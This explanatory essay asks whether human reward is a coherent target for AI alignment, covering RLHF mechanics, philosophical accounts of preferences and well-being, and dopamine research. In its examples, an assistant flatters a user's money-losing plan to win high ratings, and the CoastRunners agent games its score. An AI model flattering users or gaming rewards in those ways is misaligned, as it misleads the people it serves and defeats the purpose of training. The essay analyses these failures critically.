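# Is Human Reward a Coherent Target for AI Alignment?

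## How human judgement becomes a reward signal

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, or what is good for people (the two can differ). One of its most widely used methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system on human judgement. People compare or rate the system's outputs, a separate model learns to predict their judgements, and training then pushes the system towards outputs that this model scores highly. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) count ChatGPT and Claude among the systems that came to depend on RLHF in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*.

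With RLHF, developers do not have to write down what a good answer is. But the result depends on the quality of human judgements, and people judge inconsistently, disagree with each other and are swayed by flattery. This raises doubts, partly technical and partly philosophical, about whether these judgements define a clear goal that a machine could sensibly pursue.

### Learning from a number

In reinforcement learning, a system observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward signal. The training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Over many rounds, this shapes the system's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. The rewards come from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. A video game's scoring rules already provide such a function.

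Most things people want done do not come with a score that a computer can calculate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to compute "well scrambled" from the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough formula may satisfy the formula without scrambling the egg well. They instead asked an evaluator (anyone who gives feedback on a system's behaviour) to watch two clips of one or two seconds each and pick the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds.

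Reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too many for a person to score every move. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" instead trained a reward model, which predicts human feedback, and used its predictions as the reward signal. Evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

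People also find comparing easier than giving marks out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and found early on that evaluators struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

### One comparison, followed through

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one procedure for turning human judgement into a reward signal, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The procedure started with a language model that already imitated answers written by people. Suppose a job applicant pastes in a cover letter and asks whether it is ready to send. The model writes two answers. Answer A points out that the letter never mentions the experience required in the advert. Answer B calls the letter excellent.

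An evaluator reads both answers and picks A. She is a contractor, not the applicant, so she has to guess what the applicant wanted. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 such contractors and had them rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The choice then goes to the reward model. This is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, written r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links these numbers to choices:

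$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives each player's chance of winning.

Suppose 100 evaluators see the pair and 75 choose A. Training adjusts the scores to fit the predicted probabilities to the recorded choices, and for a single pair the best fit is a prediction of 75%. Setting the formula equal to 0.75 gives e^(r(A)−r(B)) = 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the reward gap is ln 3, about 1.10. A 90% majority would give ln 9, about 2.20, and an even split would give zero.

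The gap measures how predictably people choose A, not how much better A is. A dangerous error that most evaluators miss therefore produces a much smaller gap than a spelling mistake they all notice. The 75% could also arise in two ways: three-quarters of the evaluators may firmly prefer A, or each evaluator may waver and choose A three times in four. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the formula as a model of how a noisy or unreliable evaluator answers, which fits the second case better.

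The number also depends on what the developer assumes about evaluators' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an evaluator answers at random, however obvious the comparison. Under that assumption, the same 75 votes out of 100 imply a gap of ln 3.5, or about 1.25.

The comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to both scores leaves every predicted choice the same, so the comparisons cannot show whether the scores should be 1.10 and 0 or 6.10 and 5. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero. A positive score therefore does not mean "good", and the scores of two terrible answers can differ as much as those of two excellent ones. This does no harm when choosing between answers to the same prompt, but it is a problem for anyone who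 wants to read the score as an amount of human benefit.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to update the language model. If candid comments on cover letters score higher than the language model's usual answers, it becomes more likely to produce them. No person takes part in this step, and Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

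The policy does not simply maximise the score, however. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and an answer y as

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts and over the answers that the policy gives. Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets how much drift costs. An answer that the new policy gives ten times as readily as the old one incurs a penalty of β × ln 10, or 2.3β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

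Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from giving only one kind of answer, and it keeps answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its predictions have some evidence behind them. Ziegler and colleagues asked evaluators to judge the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy rewarded for positive sentiment would have ended up producing nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues use the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score means a better result.

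So the penalty limits how far developers rely on the reward model. It pulls the trained model towards the starting model, even where that model has faults, and adds no information about what people want.

The penalty weight β strongly affects which answer the applicant gets. If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, the odds of giving A rather than B would equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A)−r(B))/β). If the starting model gave both answers equally often, then with the reward gap of ln 3 and β = 1, the trained policy would give A three times as often as B, which matches the evaluators' choices. With β = 0.1, the ratio would be 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, so B would almost disappear even though a quarter of the evaluators preferred it. Real training may not go that far, but a weaker penalty still pushes the policy further towards A.

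The method works well when judged by the evaluators' preferences. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A separate group of contractors, whose judgements had not been used in training, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people, but it is not evidence about humanity as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

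### Where human feedback is still in use

By 2026, human feedback was one of several sources of reward. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes a rough division of labour. When a question has a right answer, as in mathematics or code that must pass a test, developers can reward the system automatically for correct answers. When there is no right answer, as in judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer, they use preferences. Other AI models can supply some of these preferences in place of people.

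The laboratories' disclosures fit that picture but do not establish the proportions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", though Anthropic does not specify whether people or models expressed the preferences. The company adds that it may train on chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes a similar mixture for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, with data generated by other models and possibly users' feedback. It also mentions an automated system that graded the model's work in some training exercises.

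Google DeepMind is more explicit about the human role, listing human-preference data next to reinforcement learning data in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. It is unclear how much of this data the company used, or for what. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed", on a checklist that includes human annotation. Lambert calls collecting and processing human-preference data well the most opaque part of post-training, the later training that turns a general language model into an assistant.

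Researchers still build on the original design. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) treats the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, including the Bradley–Terry formula, as the standard framework for learning rewards from preferences. Human preference data was therefore still in use, but nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of a current model's behaviour it accounts for.

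### Three things called "human reward"

Suppose the assistant tells the applicant from the earlier example that her letter is excellent. She feels a little pleasure, which comes from her brain's own reward signal. She then presses the thumbs-up button, which is human feedback. Some weeks later, a reward model trained on many such presses gives a similar reply a score of 2.3, and the next assistant learns from that score.

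All three can be called human reward, but one can easily occur without the others. If the assistant had told her that the letter missed the point of the advert, she might have winced and still pressed thumbs-up, because the advice was right. She might have enjoyed the praise and pressed nothing. The reward model also scores replies that no one has read.

Lambert and colleagues trace the term "reward" to the study of animal learning. *The Nature of Preferences*, a later book chapter by Lambert, quotes Singh, Lewis and Barto, who liken the rewards of reinforcement learning to those that evolution hard-wired into animals. In that comparison the reward belongs to the learner, whereas in RLHF the learner is the language model and its reward is a prediction of a human evaluator's choice. The procedure does not measure what happens in the evaluator's brain.

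None of the three need be the alignment target, which is whatever in a person or group an AI system is meant to serve, such as their preferences, well-being or moral values. A score is at best a measurable proxy for that target. Discussing their own results, Ziegler and colleagues warned that when the same pool of evaluators both trains and grades a model, a high grade shows that the model has fitted "the human reward" but does not show that the evaluations capture what matters.

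### What coherence would require

Whether human reward is a coherent target depends on four questions. Is there a determinate target? Can a number represent it? Can human judgement reveal it? Does it survive strong optimisation for ever higher scores?

The InstructGPT project gives a reason to doubt that human reward is a determinate target. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, Ouyang and colleagues told evaluators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Both instructions are reasonable, and they can lead evaluators to rank the same two answers in opposite orders. There may be a right weighting that the researchers had not found, or there may be none until somebody chooses one.

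Giving each answer a numerical score limits which preferences can be represented. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, reward gaps add up. If 75% of people choose A over B and 75% choose B over a third answer C, each gap is ln 3, so the gap between A and C is ln 9, which implies that 90% choose A over C. People's actual choices may differ. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

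Even when a target can be measured on a single scale, evaluators may fail to recognise it. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. An agreement rate shows how often evaluators disagree, but not whether those who agree are relying on the same shortcut. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarising experiments, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and evaluators liked the results. The researchers suspected that some evaluators were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

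A reward model can predict most human choices correctly and still be a poor target for optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes a tacit assumption that the same policy is best under both the learned reward and the true reward. Comparisons between typical answers do little to test this assumption, because training a policy to score highly may lead it to produce unusual ones.

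Lambert and colleagues list similar assumptions behind RLHF: that human preferences exist, that people can quantify and measure all of them, and that a higher reward means better behaviour. They also quote the most confident statement of the opposite view, from Leike and colleagues in 2018, who held that learning a reward from feedback works whatever the user's preferences or ethical outlook, "provided we can supply enough feedback".

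That proviso addresses only some of the difficulties. More feedback averages out random errors, but it does not correct a mistake that most evaluators share, and it does not help if there is no target to find. Strictly speaking, coherence concerns only whether a determinate target exists and whether a number can represent it. If human judgement reveals the target poorly, or optimisation distorts it, the aim may still be coherent but hard to achieve.

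## What a reward signal could stand for in a person

A man wants to put his savings of £40,000 into a coffee kiosk. He expects to sell 1,000 cups a month and make £2 on each, but the rent is £3,000 a month, so by his own figures he will lose £1,000 a month. He asks an AI assistant what it thinks of the plan. The assistant calls it excellent, and he gives the answer five stars.

Training on that rating makes the next assistant slightly more likely to flatter. Whether this is a failure depends on the alignment target, and people who write about AI use several words for it (intentions, desires, values) as if they meant the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets. The five-star rating is accurate for some of them and wrong for others.

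### Six targets for one rating

The simplest possibility is that reward stands for how well the system follows the person's instructions. An advantage is that anyone can check the result against the request. The man asked for an opinion and got one, so five stars is fair by this standard. But literal obedience can go badly wrong. Gabriel's examples are King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched turn to gold, and an AI system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners for points. It got a high score by driving in circles and never finished the race.

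A system could instead follow expressed intentions, meaning what the person has in mind when making the request. Asked to tidy a house, it would avoid wrecking it without being told. Under this target, whether the rating was right depends on what the man wanted. The answer failed him if he wanted to find out whether the kiosk would make money, but it did its job if he had signed the lease last week and wanted some encouragement. Gabriel's main worry is that a person may intend something foolish or cruel, and a system that follows his intentions perfectly will then help him do it.

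Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, whatever the person says or means. Behaviour is easy to observe, welfare economists have studied this approach at length, and a system that watches people can respond in real time. Revealed preferences are also the target that best fits a star rating. The man gave five stars when he could have given one, and if he comes back tomorrow for more praise, that is further evidence that he prefers it.

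Gabriel sees no clear reason why behaviour should have this authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they care too little about the future, and some want other people to fail. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test of self-control in which children receive the treats on whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the two on the other tray, even though they understand the rule. Taken at face value, their behaviour shows that they prefer fewer treats.

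One remedy is to aim for informed preferences, which are what a person would want if he were rational and knew the facts. This reverses the verdict on the kiosk, because the man would surely have wanted to hear about the monthly loss had he noticed it. His rating cannot show this, since the flattering answer helps keep him uninformed. Somebody has to work out what he would have wanted, so the target no longer rests on observation alone. Information also does not improve a person's aims. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including hurting oneself or others.

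The reward could instead stand for what is good for the man, which Gabriel calls interest or well-being. People disagree about this less than one might expect, since most accept that health, security, education and relationships belong in a good life. A system that served people's interests would also not help them harm themselves. By this standard the five-star rating is wrong, because the man is about to lose his savings. However, something can be in a person's interest even if he is not entitled to it. Suppose the £40,000 belonged to his sister, and he paid himself a salary from it until the kiosk closed. A glowing report that persuaded her to invest might then serve his interests well.

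An objection to that report has to appeal to values, Gabriel's remaining candidate. A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Values can cover justice, rights, animals and people not yet born. They can also combine the other targets, for example by letting people direct a system as they like unless someone else gets hurt. Developers would not have to settle whether moral facts exist, since in practice a system can only follow people's beliefs about value.

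The rating is wrong if honesty or the sister's money matters most, but it may be right if kindness does. Someone has to choose between these standards, and Gabriel thinks the hard part is finding a fair way to choose. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even moral philosophers, legal scholars and medical ethicists would not agree on one list of values. It also argues that RLHF does not solve this problem, because its evaluators are rarely experts in ethics and tend to reward a confident tone and tidy formatting.

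So the five-star rating is accurate as a measure of the customer's instructions or revealed preferences, but not of his informed preferences or, when the savings are his own, his interests. Whether it accurately measures his intentions or values depends on facts that the rating does not contain. A thousand more ratings from flattered customers would not settle which of these the reward should stand for. Developers settle that, knowingly or not, when they decide whom to ask and what to ask them.

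### Three accounts of what is good for someone

A reward signal could stand for a person's interests, but philosophers disagree about what those consist of. They use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is valuable only as a means. The usual classification of theories of well-being comes from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes before proposing a more expansive one. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

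The praise leaves the man worse off on all three. At £1,000 a month, his money runs out in 40 months, even if the kiosk costs nothing. He ends up unhappy, without the business he wanted or any security.

The theories give different answers when pleasant illusions have no unpleasant consequences. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes the extreme case, in which neuropsychologists can stimulate a person's brain so that he feels as if he is writing a great novel or making a friend while he floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his head. Nozick asks whether the person should plug in for life after choosing his experiences.

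If the experience machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, a hedonist should recommend it. A desire theorist would first ask what the person wants. Most people who want to write a novel want the novel to exist, so the machine leaves their desire unfulfilled, even though they never find out. Someone who wants only the feeling of having written one gets what they want. An objective list theorist would say that even this person misses out, because they have no real friends and have achieved nothing.

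Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in and concluded that something matters to them besides experience. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Robert Nozick's "The Experience Machine"* describes two machines he then added to the offer. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and a result machine would produce real effects in the world. He expected people to refuse these too, because they want to live their lives themselves, in contact with reality.

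It is uncertain how much this proves. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's few paragraphs to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in them. A hedonist can also accept that people want contact with reality but deny that getting it makes their lives go better.

An AI assistant can create a small version of this case without electrodes. Suppose the man shows it a bad poem that nobody else will read, and it tells him the poem is wonderful. He is delighted, nothing bad happens afterwards, and he gives the assistant five stars. A hedonist would now call the rating correct. An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would still call it too high. A desire theorist would say it depends on whether the man wanted to write well or to feel like a poet.

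### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

Under hedonism, the purpose of ratings seems clear. They should report how good an experience felt, though that is harder than it sounds. Psychologists distinguish experienced utility, the pleasure or pain a person feels during an episode, from decision utility, the weight the person gives that episode when making a choice. The two would match if people always chose what felt best.

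Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, separated them in a cold-water experiment. Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied, and the students used a control to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout. They expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat.

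The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus an extra half-minute, so anyone who wanted as little pain as possible would choose the short one. But 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose the long one. The first minute hurt about equally in both, with average discomfort at 60 seconds of 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long. Discomfort then fell by an average of 2.65 points in the last 30 seconds of the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. The sample was small, but the researchers repeated the experiment without the running reports of discomfort, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

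Kahneman and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a past episode mostly by its worst and last moments, and largely neglect how long it lasted. They illustrate this with discomfort scores taken every five minutes. One episode runs 2, 5, 8 and another runs 2, 5, 8, 4. The second contains more total discomfort, 19 compared with 15, but its worst and last scores average 6, while those of the first average 8. People who saw such scores in an earlier study judged the second episode much less unpleasant.

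Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. They are less sure about a doctor who prolongs a painful procedure with a milder ending so that the patient will remember it as less unpleasant. Few patients would agree to extra pain for a better memory. Yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one, and people usually consider first-hand experience better information. The researchers leave open which preference should count, so appealing to informed preferences may not settle such conflicts.

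Users typically rate an answer or a conversation after it has finished, so a similar bias could affect their ratings. The cold-water experiment did not test conversations, but if the pattern carries over, a tedious exchange with a charming last paragraph could score higher than a short and useful one. Choices may not even track enjoyment at the time. Sotala points to research showing that wanting and liking depend on distinct processes in the brain, and that an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the broader point that people have preferences at several levels of abstraction and over several time horizons, and that nothing in the preferences themselves shows which should take priority.

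### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that preferences are the wrong kind of target for alignment. They call the opposing view preferentism and describe it as a cluster of four theses. They think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four.

| Preferentist thesis | Objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
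|---|---|
| People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. | People depart from this in systematic ways, and they build their preferences out of reasons and values. |
| Rational agents maximise expected utility (the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), and AI systems should do the same. | Rationality does not require this, and the theory is silent about which preferences are acceptable. |
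| A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. | A person's preferences change over time, vary with context and may be unacceptable. |
| A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. | The preferences that developers collect may differ from what is good for people or morally right. |

Preferentism remains influential. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls it the dominant technical paradigm. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, finds that most widely deployed systems rest on the assumption that behaviour matching people's preferences also matches their values.

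Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that preferences are not basic. A preference ranks one option above another without recording the reasons. It could reflect a tendency to choose the option, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by various standards, such as honesty or kindness. He then weighs these evaluations against each other where possible (some values may not be comparable), and only after this does he have a preference. Finally, he decides.

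Suppose two people give five stars to an assistant's praise for the same bad plan. One enjoys the warmth, while the other wants accuracy above all and believes the praise is accurate. If the assistant instead points out, in a rather cold tone, that the plan would lose money every month, the first person gives it a lower rating and the second is grateful. To predict these reactions, a developer needs to know what each person values, but a model trained on the original ratings can't learn this because the two ratings are identical.

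Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider reward learning reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade cost against quality or time against comfort. For anything broader, they propose standards that fit the system's social role. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as an ideal assistant would. It should admit when it is unsure what someone wants, avoid pretending that a hard choice is easy, put a person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and refuse to harm others. Such an assistant would tell the man about the £1,000 and leave the decision to him.

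They also argue that RLHF already works roughly like this, although it is described in terms of preferences. The contractors who trained InstructGPT judged answers by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not by what they themselves would enjoy. Their choices served as evidence about a standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it a misconception that the method recovers a "true reward function" in a person's head. In a footnote, they question whether a human reward function is a coherent idea and refer readers to the philosopher Patrick Butlin.

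This describes paid evaluators with written guidelines well. It fits the kiosk owner less well, because no one asked him to apply a standard when he pressed five stars. He may have been judging the quality of the advice or saying thank you. The more a company relies on ratings from users, the less it can assume that those ratings all measure the same thing.

### Justifying a standard to people with preferences

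Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its role-based standards. They favour a demanding version of this idea, in which developers must be able to justify the standards to each of these people on grounds that none can reasonably reject.

A preferentist has a strong reply. If asked why he accepts a rule that assistants must be honest about money, the man will probably mention things he wants, such as keeping his savings, and someone who rejects the rule will also mention things she wants. If the negotiators simply balance these wants against each other, they are still aggregating preferences. If they set some wants aside as unreasonable, they need a theory of what is reasonable, and the people they overrule may not share it. Preferentism at least doesn't tell people what they ought to want.

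Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer part of this. They expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Two people who want different things from life can both accept "point out serious financial errors". Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, people don't need to agree, and each can use a system that suits them. Where people need to agree but don't, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following norms that those people would hypothetically accept. This last step is weaker because somebody has to guess what they would accept, which raises the same difficulty as informed preferences.

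*Position* (2026) criticizes the proposal from the opposite side, arguing that if the negotiators hold harmful values, they may endorse those values, and the fair procedure then gives the values a legitimacy they do not deserve. It proposes minimum objective requirements that are not open to negotiation, which would rule out many preferences that people really have. This makes the preferentist's question more pressing, since those people will want to know who set the requirements.

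People therefore have to rely on preferences at some point, at least when they choose the standards. This does little to support using the man's five-star rating as a target. He may sincerely want assistants to be blunt about money, vote for a rule that requires it, and still give five stars to flattery on a bad evening. A preferentist can say that his vote also expresses a preference, and a more considered one than his rating. If so, the rating is only one piece of evidence about what he wants, and a system that maximises it may work against the preference that matters more.

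## The brain's own reward function as a target

A person's ratings, votes and considered judgements all draw on values the person has learned. People start life disposed to find some things rewarding and others unpleasant, and much of what they later care about develops from that disposition. An AI system could try to serve this original disposition instead of the learned values. Patrick Butlin, the philosopher to whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer their readers, asks in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) whether the disposition would make a good alignment target.

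### The values a person starts with

In reinforcement learning, a reward function defines the best behaviour, which is whatever earns the most reward, and describes the feedback the learner gets. Butlin uses only the second role to explain what a human reward function could be. He defines it as a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having values for the purpose of learning what else is valuable. In a normal person, food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. Ice cream, books, sports and particular friends are not in the function, because people have to learn to value them.

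Butlin's definition of the reward function needs the word "innate" because learned values also drive later learning. Suppose a girl eats her first ice cream. She responds innately to rich food, so she comes to value ice cream, and then the chimes of the van that sells it. Because she now values the chimes, she can come to like the street corner where she hears them best. Without the word "innate", everything she had come to like would count as part of her reward function.

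Butlin calls the reward function a person's most fundamental values, since the others are learned from it and depend on circumstances. The girl might have loved pastries if her town had had no ice-cream van. A developer could find the function attractive as a target because it seems more stable than a person's current wants, but a value does not have more authority because it came first. At forty, she may care more about her health than about sugar, and she is unlikely to agree that sugar should take priority because she liked it earlier.

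Butlin avoids the question of authority by judging a target by its results. On his test, a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on them would be good for that person. To apply the test, he uses goods proposed by objective list theorists, including happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge and achievement. He also advises caution about any target that would give a high score to a life of direct brain stimulation or a life in something like Nozick's experience machine.

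### What a high-reward life would contain

If a system arranged the girl's life to bring her as much reward as possible, she would have plenty to eat and little physical suffering. She would also have good relationships if high levels of social reward require real friends and family, as Butlin supposes for the sake of argument. He thinks she would presumably be happy as a result. She would most likely lack knowledge, achievement and the development of her abilities.

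He answers that people seem to find learning rewarding in itself. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, meaning that people explore, play and pursue goals without external rewards. If progress in learning is one of the brain's innate rewards, a high-reward life would include acquiring knowledge and skills.

Animals show something similar. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes a 1957 experiment in which William Dember and colleagues put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which look nearly constant to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which keep changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. When the researchers compared horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats shifted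 towards the stripes, so the direction of the stripes did not explain the result. Dember proposed that a pattern becomes simpler to an animal as it grows familiar, and the animal then prefers one slightly more complex than it is used to.

There is also an evolutionary reason to expect intrinsic rewards. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues searched for the reward functions that would make a simulated creature evolutionarily successful across different environments. In two computational experiments, the best functions could produce both intrinsic and extrinsic motivation.

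This only partly supports Butlin's optimism. A computer game that became harder at the right pace could reward the girl's progress for decades without teaching her anything she could use elsewhere. Evolution also favours reward functions that help creatures reproduce, whether or not they make anyone's life go well. For example, the taste for sugar was probably more useful to the girl's ancestors than it is to her.

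### Prediction errors and dopamine

A system can serve the brain reward function only if somebody can find out what that function is. The best-known evidence comes from research on how brains learn. In temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, a learner estimates the value V of each situation, meaning how much reward to expect from there on. After each step it calculates a prediction error. In the form that Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre (2013) use, with the terms renamed, this is

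$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{current state})$$

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive error raises the learner's estimate for the situation it has just left, and a negative one lowers it.

On the first afternoon the van's chimes mean nothing to the girl, so their value is 0. She then gets ice cream, worth 1, and expects nothing after it, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If she corrects her estimate by half the error each time, the chimes are worth 0.5 after one afternoon, 0.75 after two and eventually close to 1. By then the ice cream produces almost no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when she hears the chimes, because she expected nothing before they started. With γ = 0.9, it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the van then drives past without stopping, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 =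 −1.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported much the same pattern in macaques. They recorded midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), 55 to 80% of these neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change at a fully expected reward, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come.

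Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. A rat that already knows one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats under these conditions, and the rats did learn about the second cue. Other researchers found that inhibiting the neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa think the basic resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

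Dopamine activity resembles the prediction error, δ, rather than the reward, r. The girl's hundredth ice cream may be as rewarding as her first, with r still equal to 1, yet produce no prediction error. A system that tried to maximise bursts of dopamine would therefore give her pleasant surprises, and might keep her from coming to expect anything good. To find r, we would have to infer it from the prediction errors, which requires the right theory of how she learns.

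That theory is now in dispute. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many do not signal reward prediction errors at all. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine signal about actions instead of rewards. Even in the pathway where the classic pattern is clearest, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the basic formula does not predict. Dudhabhate and Costa note that the model can account for this with a small change that makes value rise more steeply near the goal.

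Other findings challenge more than the details of the standard view, which predicts that an animal should learn more in an hour if it experiences twice as many pairings of a cue and a reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each pairing when rewards are further apart, so the total learned in a fixed period does not depend on the number of pairings. The paper explains this with a model in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to its possible causes. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises one such model, in which dopamine signals that one event causes another instead of signalling a prediction error. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024) argue in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* that some predictions of temporal-difference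 learning conflict with experiments, and they also propose an alternative.

People may still have a reward function, but nobody can yet measure it by recording dopamine, since the same recording would imply different rewards under different theories.

### Wanting, liking and the electrode

Reward is also a difficult target because a brain can treat something as rewarding in more than one sense. As Sotala noted, wanting something and liking it can occur separately. In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield describe incentive salience, a theory in which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge develops this distinction. An animal may like sugar because of a stored value that stays the same, while its bodily state changes how much it wants the sugar.

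Experiments with rats show how quickly hunger can change the value of food. Barto describes a 1971 study in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley to food. When the experimenter fed some of them before a test, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to discover that food is less rewarding on a full stomach. Anyone who inferred the value of food from running speed would have got different answers for the same rat depending on whether it had just been fed.

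Butlin regards the relation between pleasure and reward as uncertain. If they are the same thing, then any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, including one inside an experience machine. This does not follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or only one kind of reward. Berridge's distinction makes it harder to treat the two as identical, because an animal's motivation to seek food can change while its liking for the food stays the same.

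Electrical stimulation of the brain is the clearest example of the problem. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that stimulating the septal area and some other regions of a rat's brain worked as positive reinforcement, meaning that rats repeated the actions that produced it. The current did not feed or warm the rats. If such a signal counts as reward, a system whose goal was to give the girl a high-reward life could implant an electrode instead of giving her ice cream.

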